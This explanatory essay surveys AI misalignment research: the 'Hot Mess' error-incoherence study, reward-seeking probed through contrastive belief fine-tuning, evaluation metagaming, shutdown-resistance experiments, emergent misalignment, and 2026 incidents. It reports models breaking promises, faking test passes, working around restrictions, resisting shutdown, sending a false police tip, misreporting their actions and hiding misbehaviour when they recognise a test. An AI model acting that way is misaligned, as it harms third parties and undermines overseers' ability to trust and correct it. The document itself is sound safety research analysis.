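The 2026 study replaced these opinions with a measurement. Suppose a model answers the same question several times and the correct answer, or target, is t. Call each answer y and the average answer ȳ. The distance of an answer from the target has two parts:

y − t = (y − ȳ) + (ȳ − t)

The second part, ȳ − t, is the bias, which is the same in every attempt. The first part is the answer's deviation from the model's own average, and the average square of these deviations is the variance. When we square both sides and average over all attempts, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves:

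Error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error incoherence = variance / error

Here are three models whose target is 0:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first two models have the same amount of error, so an ordinary score would not distinguish them. The third model's answers vary, but they all miss in the same direction, so nearly all of its error is bias.

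Error incoherence can be 1 only if the average answer is right, which random guessing doesn't always achieve. If a model picks among four options with equal probability, its average answer puts 25 percent on each option, while the target puts 100 percent on one. By the Brier score, which adds up squared differences between probabilities, the model's squared bias and variance are both 0.75, so its error incoherence is only 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a measure based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, but the Brier score gave similar trends.

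### Models and tasks

The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, so the models are now old. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them can reason at length in text before answering.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also attempted the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check each fix. Other questions covered AI safety, such as whether the models would accept changes to their training objectives. Each model usually attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

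For programming, the researchers recorded which tests passed in each attempt. If a model passes a given test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. A test the model never passes therefore counts as pure bias, even if the model fails only because it lacks the skill.

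With several tests, error incoherence depends on how a model's failures are distributed across them. Suppose one model always passes test A and always fails test B, while another passes each test half the time. Both pass half their tests on average, but the first has an error incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5.

### Longer attempts have less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that errors were more incoherent with longer reasoning, for every leading model and type of task. The same happened on programming tasks as models took more actions. Open-ended safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, which also generally increased with longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at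 a question about being disconnected.

A commenter on a critique of the study called this result trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But those mistakes aren't necessarily more varied, since a model can fail a hard question the same way every time. The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those longer than the model's median for that question from those that were shorter. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, which difficulty alone can't explain.

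This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. An attempt may run long because the model has already gone off track or is unsure how to proceed. In support of this explanation, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budget, a setting that allows more thinking before an answer.

Averaging had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 9, its error incoherence is 0.5. Averaging nine independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 and the error incoherence to 0.1. This works well for answers to questions, but it can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a customer's database.

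No published study seems to have repeated these measurements on the models of 2026. The closest later evidence is from *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which compared agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks. On one measure of similarity, pairs of successful attempts scored 0.95 and pairs of failed attempts 0.40. Failures were much less alike than successes, but they were not random. In one set of 50 airline tasks, a small model failed every attempt at 31, and it often repeated the same unsuccessful actions. A model can repeat itself because it is stuck on a bad plan, so similar attempts are not by themselves evidence of skill or a hidden goal.

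### Larger models show no single trend

If errors became steadily more consistent as AI systems grew more capable, that would support the picture of a powerful agent single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as models grew, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Reasoning length predicted how consistent the errors were better than model size did.

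The abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, calls this selective because consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of length their most robust finding. That is a fair reading of the results, and it means that size alone gives little basis for predicting how a much more capable system would fail.

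### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also built an artificial case to find out which a model learns first, the right objective or the ability to pursue it reliably. They wrote a simple program, called an optimizer, that finds the lowest point of a smooth four-dimensional valley. The height at a point x is:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and A is a matrix that determines the valley's shape. The researchers made the valley curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes it harder to descend. The program took fixed-length steps in the steepest downhill direction, and they recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

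They then trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each prediction started from a correct position during training, but during testing each network continued from the position it had reached itself, so its errors could accumulate over 2,048 steps. The researchers compared the final positions with the lowest point.

Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions. If that held for real agents, their remaining failures would look more like accidents than like competent pursuit of another goal.

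The experiment is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. A small network that stalls halfway down the valley has a large bias, but nothing indicates that it is aiming for a different point. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* raises this objection, which is that a large bias can reflect a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The networks also always chose their most probable next digit, so their variance came from different starting points, whereas the variance in the tests of language models came from repeated attempts at the same problem.

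The researchers also offer a theoretical argument. A language model moves through an enormous number of possible states as it writes or acts, and only an extremely small fraction of all the systems that could do so optimize a fixed goal. The critique replies that systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, yet training produces them. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said that every such property takes a lot of training to produce. That leaves open whether competence or the intended goal will be harder to train.

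### Are inconsistent errors harmless?

Error incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose an early model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. The successor's total error is 100 times smaller, and its consistent error is 900 times smaller, but its error incoherence is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the early model. The researchers say clearly that they are measuring the makeup of errors and not their frequency, but readers could still take "more incoherent" to mean that a model is getting worse.

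The word "coherent" caused much of the argument. In ordinary use, a coherent agent has compatible goals and acts on them sensibly. The study used the word to mean that errors were consistent across samples, so a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. In reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher distinguished this from two things the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

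In the later version of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the researchers accordingly replaced the conference abstract's term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". One of them also apologized for writing the accompanying blog post too hastily and toned down its claims. But in the revised abstract, the researchers still predict that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which goes well beyond what they measured.

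There is a reasonable argument that the two kinds of coherence are connected. A highly capable agent with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best, and would take it every time. An AI whose failures vary from one attempt to the next may not be that kind of agent. A commenter who defended the study on these grounds considered the evidence very weak, but thought it favored confusion over scheming. However, a good strategy may itself require randomness. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move at random, and someone who measured only the moves would mistake that strategy for noise.

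Inconsistent agents can also be very powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 percent has an effectiveness of 30. Humans are arguably less coherent than nematodes, but another commenter on the critique remarked that orcas trying to build a civilization would do much better living alongside nematodes than humans.

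The choice of tasks is a more serious limit for anyone worried about AI systems exploiting their training. The researchers divide bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible on their tasks, which had sound answer keys and tests. They expect it to dominate where the objective is poor, because greater capability removes the other errors but not that one, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

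The coding agent that fakes test results belongs in this last category. If researchers grade it on the same tests it fakes, it passes them all, and error incoherence can't be calculated because the measured error and variance are both zero. To detect the faking, researchers would need to score the agent's programs against what the user wanted.

### Do longer tasks require coherence?

Several critics found it odd to predict that AI would become less coherent while companies were training it to complete ever longer projects. The best-known measurements of that progress come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot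 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Completing longer tasks requires either making very few mistakes or recovering from them well. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model must get each step right 99.3 percent of the time to succeed in half of its attempts. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.93 percent. A model that can complete tasks this long also has more of the ability it would need to carry out a planned strategy, whatever its motives.

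But the time horizon indicates how often models fail, whereas error incoherence measures how inconsistent their failures are across attempts. For example, two models could each complete half of a set of day-long tasks. If the first always completes the same half and never the rest, its error incoherence is 0. If the second completes every task in half of its attempts, its error incoherence is 0.5. Both have the same time horizon, so METR's trend is compatible with either kind of failure. The trend does suggest that the lengths at which Sonnet 4 became erratic in 2025 are a poor guide to the lengths at which current models become erratic.

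The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of time may not mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

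Progress has also been uneven across types of work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that is competent at long programming tasks may therefore not be as competent at judgment, which an agent would need to plan around its overseers.

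### One goal, several routes

Suppose an agent is determined to avoid being shut down and succeeds four times. It deletes the shutdown program the first time, copies itself elsewhere the second, persuades the operator to wait the third, and changes the schedule the fourth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, which is how consistently repeated attempts succeed or fail, from trajectory consistency, which is how similar the agent's approaches are. This agent has outcome consistency but not trajectory consistency, because it gets the same result in a different way each time.

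If researchers record only whether the shutdown happened, the agent fails the same way every time and its error incoherence is 0. If they instead record which of five actions it took (the four above or compliance), with compliance as the target, its squared bias under the Brier score is 1.25 and its variance is 0.75, so its error incoherence is 0.375. With many equally common routes, it would be close to 0.5. The agent is equally determined in both cases, so the scores differ only because researchers described its behavior differently.

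Most of the measurements by Hägele and colleagues record outcomes, such as the chosen answer or the tests passed, which suits this case. Their measurements on open-ended safety questions could more easily count different arguments for the same refusal as variation. To find a persistent goal, researchers have to record the result the agent might be seeking, which they may not know in advance.

### Misbehavior under a rare condition

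Another objection in the critique is that the study assumes away deceptive schemers. One of the researchers replied that a schemer fits the framework well, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, which is bias. That is true if the test leads the schemer to act, but a schemer that behaves well throughout the test makes no errors to analyze. The safety questions are especially limited here because they mostly ask a model to describe its own inclinations, and a schemer could give the approved answer.

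The measure can also count a reliable response to a rare condition as noise. In the multiple-choice tests, each question came with ten different sets of worked examples, and the model answered three times with each set. Suppose a phrase in one set always makes the model answer 3, while with the other nine sets the model always gives the correct answer, 0. Three of its 30 answers are wrong. The average answer is 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.09, the variance is 0.81, and the mean squared error is their sum, 0.9. Error incoherence is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9, even though the model always gives the same answer when shown the same examples.

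A model that is wrong every time with one set of examples and never with the others can get the same overall result as a model that answers 3 at random in a tenth of its attempts with every set. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to analyze each set separately.

Thirty attempts are also too few to reveal very rare behavior. A random fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts has only about a 3 percent chance of appearing in 30. More attempts would eventually expose it, but they won't expose behavior that depends on a condition the test never includes. To find such behavior, researchers have to guess the condition, such as the model's belief that nobody is watching or that misbehavior will be rewarded, and then change it while keeping everything else the same.

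## Does misbehavior change with what the model believes it will gain?

If the coding agent fakes test results because it believes it will gain from faking them, it should stop when it no longer believes this. A belief here is any information in the model that guides its answers and actions as though it were true. Suppose the agent learns that nobody will look at the test results on this job, because the user plans to run the program by hand. An agent that fakes passes to satisfy whoever checks its work will stop, or will fake something the user can see, while one that overwrites tests because it loses track during long sessions will keep doing so at the same rate.

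However, a strategy that selection produced without any planning by the agent may not respond to payoffs. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back with its bill, and usually finishes the motion even if someone takes the egg away halfway. Similarly, an agent that faked test passes throughout training might keep faking them when they earn nothing, so indifference to payoffs doesn't prove a malfunction.

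A habit can also look like a response to expected rewards. If the graded tasks in training often mentioned hidden tests, the agent might have learned to fake results whenever those words appear. Telling it about hidden tests would then increase the faking, even though the agent had not reasoned about rewards. A malfunction could also vary with the stakes, for example if high stakes make a model reason longer and its errors become more erratic. The best evidence of a planned strategy is that the model switches to whichever action it believes will be rewarded, and switches back when researchers reverse that belief.

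### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show that describing payoffs in the prompt is an unreliable way to change a model's beliefs about them. In one test, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A saved copy of OpenAI's o3 from late in training ignored the user and answered 4. But some models concluded that such set-ups were traps. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing to serve the user.

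The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific set of material. They began with choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and textbook pages, set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. It wrote about 4,600 more in which some other party prefers loops. None of the documents showed an AI model obeying either party, because the model being fine-tuned might simply have copied that behavior.

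The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and the other party preferred loops, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The other party was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law, which the researchers expected to have little influence. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

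The second party addresses a problem found in the pilot experiments. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to be helpful. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favored comprehensions and decided that the leadership must support EU law. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

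Let R₁ be the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them, and R₂ the rate in the copy whose grader prefers loops. The simplest measure is the difference, R₁ − R₂. But a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further, so for averages the researchers used the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A simplified model makes the measure easier to interpret. Suppose that, on the log-odds scale, the model starts at a baseline b, moves by g toward whatever the grader wants and by d toward whatever the other party wants. The first copy ends at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d. Subtracting gives:

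Δ = 2(g − d)

The baseline cancels, along with anything else that affects both copies equally. A positive gap means the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the other party's, but it may still give the other party's wishes considerable weight.

### What the contrasting beliefs revealed

The researchers first tested the measure on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. In the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. The measure did worse on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible but also spares them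 from faulting the measure.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that learning to cheat had made them more attentive to graders in general.

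The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

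The researchers separately examined several explanations for the rise, including longer reasoning and late checkpoints being better at absorbing documents, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The flat gaps between the other parties don't by themselves rule out better absorption, because in the simplified model it would multiply every gap by the same factor, and a gap near zero would stay near zero.

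The next experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The agent was then given a programming job that requires a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needs, the agent must promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish the job only by breaking its promise. Each rate below comes from about 300 attempts.

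| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. Only the belief that honesty is rewarded changed its behavior, making it far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled the leadership's position on lying, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise. The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

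These results are hard to explain as breakdown or noise, because a fault wouldn't follow the grader's preferences in both directions. A fixed habit explains them equally poorly, because the researchers invented the preferences after the original training. The late checkpoint seems to have represented its grader's preferences and acted on them, which makes its behavior a planned strategy in a modest sense. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened the tendency, so it may also be a selected strategy. A skeptic could call the behavior a general habit of doing whatever the model associates with graders, but such a habit would meet Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of a motive.

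None of this is evidence of a long-term goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, notes that its definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it for another purpose, as a schemer would. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about what happens after the task, for example by convincing it that a high score will lead developers to retrain it.

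The results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning may have altered the models in unintended ways. Chance variation between fine-tuning runs seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 percent, although the five runs used heavily overlapping sets of documents. The checkpoints also preceded any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

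### Models that reason about being tested

A model that adjusts its behavior to its grader benefits from knowing when it is being graded. At OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same o3 run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task presents, such as hidden tests or a monitor reading the transcript. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or never decides whether it is in training or in use.

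The model wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test in 2 percent of such tests, and that share rose to 20.6 percent during the run, although the run included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In one set of tasks, it rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

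One experiment tested whether a model's reasoning about being evaluated depends on what it stands to gain. When researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, this reasoning became significantly more common over training. They saw no such increase when they told the model that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Both versions mentioned an evaluation, so the increase depended on whether the model had an incentive to underperform.

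Metagaming didn't consistently make the model behave better or worse. In several tests, the model reasoned more about oversight but misbehaved about as often as before. A model that correctly recognizes an alignment test may still misbehave while trying to please the grader, because it guesses wrong about what the test rewards. For example, it may conclude that it should follow a harmful instruction.

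Later safety training had varied effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the test where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers say that in this last test, the model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight.

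Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good intentions if a model with bad motives would behave equally well. Suppose a well-intentioned model passes every test, while an opportunistic one passes whenever it recognizes a test and half the time otherwise. If the opportunistic model recognizes 20 percent of tests, it passes each one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and passes ten in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time, so ten passes are strong evidence of good intentions. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, it passes ten in a row about 95 percent of the time. An examiner who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely should be only 51 percent confident after ten passes that the model is well-intentioned.

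Tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use would help much more than additional tests of the same kind. Examiners can also check, as Højmark and colleagues did, whether the model still behaves well when it thinks its graders want something different.

For now, written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures exclude any reasoning about oversight that the models did not write down.

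### Incidents on real systems in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

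In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. If that belief had been driving the attack, evidence against it should have made the model stop.

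Anthropic's researchers tested this by editing the evidence in the transcript and restarting the model from those points. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model's stated belief that the systems were not real looks more like a justification for continuing than a mistake. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, which it describes as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

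Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It recognized that its target was a real company, but the company shared a name with the fictional target, so the model wrongly assumed, without trying to check, that the exercise included it. Its behavior depended on that belief, because it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

These experiments changed the models' beliefs about reality and permission but not about reward, so they don't show whether either model was trying to please a grader. They do show goal-directed behavior. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so these were planned strategies for completing the task, which is evidence against scheming. It is less clear where the biased reasoning came from. It appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during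 training, so training may not have selected for it directly.

Mythos 5 also went beyond its instructions when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). The rate alone doesn't show whether this was noise or a reliable response to something present in only some runs.

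The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) did far less damage. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-reading tool, and reached data that a website had reserved for paying users or people with an access token. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Such workarounds help complete tasks, and completing tasks usually earns reward, so it is natural to explain them as a strategy that training selected. A model could also work them out on the spot.

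A fourth group of cases involved sensitive forms on real websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the police tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", though the site contained no description. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions".

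There is no evidence that Haiku stood to gain from misleading the police. It most likely made up the form's contents as a by-product of having learned to fill in forms. Alternatively, it may not have understood what the form was for.

OpenAI's shelved model is harder to classify because the company has released so few details. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

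Pushing ahead without asking could be a strategy that training selected, if OpenAI rewarded finished tasks and gave little credit for stopping to ask. The false reports have many possible explanations. A model that loses track of its actions will misreport them by accident, and one whose graders reward reports of success may learn to report success whatever happened. If the model is instead lying deliberately, its false reports should become less common when it believes the user will check.

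The table's classification is tentative. Apart from the reruns of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, it relies on descriptions of the behavior, which are weaker evidence than experiments.

| Case | Most plausible explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Planned strategy for completing the task | By-product, if the biased reasoning is a general habit |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Planned strategy based on a false belief | Breakdown in checking the target |
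| Claude works around restrictions | Selected strategy | Planned strategy |
| Claude submits a form it should have left unsent | By-product of learning to complete forms | Breakdown |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | By-product of learning to complete web tasks | Breakdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra acts without permission | Selected strategy | Planned strategy |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its actions | Undetermined | Undetermined |

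### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

A 2025 dispute over AI models that resisted shutdown illustrates how behavior that looks strategic may have a more mundane explanation. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models small tasks on a computer. Partway through, a warning appeared that the computer would soon shut down, and the model could disable the shutdown script. In some versions, the instructions explicitly asked the model to allow the shutdown. Several models, including o3, sometimes sabotaged the script and kept working.

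Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model resisted shutdown because it had been told both to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, with no clear guidance about which came first. Many readers had taken the resistance for self-preservation, but the reasoning that Rajamanoharan and Nanda read was about completing the work, not survival. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, the models they tested stopped resisting.

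The Palisade researchers replied by testing more models and giving clearer instructions. The clearer instructions often reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always eliminate it. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of attempts despite an explicit instruction not to. Models also resisted more often when told that they would never run again afterward.

Self-preservation predicts that last result, because permanent shutdown is a greater loss. But phrases like "never run again" also precede machine rebellions in fiction, so the wording may have acted as a cue. The paper's final title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, emphasizes unfinished work. A sharper test would make finishing the task and staying on require different actions. If the model finishes the task and then lets the machine shut down, it has shown no desire to survive.

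Ambiguous instructions explain part of the behavior, but they don't make it a malfunction. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its work has still pursued a goal effectively. Developers can clarify which instruction takes priority when they foresee a conflict, but the 2026 incidents include several conflicts that nobody had foreseen.

### Lessons from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who at first seemed to sign simple sentences. When Terrace later studied the video recordings, he found that Nim had often copied signs his teachers had just made.

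Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, where a striking transcript can attract more attention than a comparison with a control group. A model trained on many stories about deceitful machines may continue such a story when a prompt reads like the start of one. Terms such as "scheming" can then make role-play, or obedience to a strongly worded prompt, sound like a hidden motive.

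Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the contrastive experiments. Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking as a measurable response, compared opposite conditions, and tested the method on models with known loyalties. They could also run the same checkpoint hundreds of times, which no one could do with Nim. They illustrate their results with transcripts they describe as cherry-picked, but their conclusions don't depend on them.

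The criticism applies more strongly to individual incidents, and it applies whether a transcript makes the model look guilty or innocent. In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After the reruns, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Taking the transcript at face value had made Claude look more innocent than the experiments later suggested.

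## Is a model that turns harmful after narrow training broken?

A model can also pick up harmful behavior that its training neither rewarded nor demonstrated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, code that an attacker could exploit. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for harmful behavior that spreads to unrelated topics after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

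Most of the model's answers were still harmless. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seemed to matter more than the code itself.

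### The evidence by 2026

Other groups have produced the effect in many models, using many kinds of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong answers about health, law, mathematics and other subjects. After they trained GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, it responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

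Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, and they separately tracked whether a model had lost ability or merely stopped refusing requests. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate gives little information about how a particular model misbehaves.

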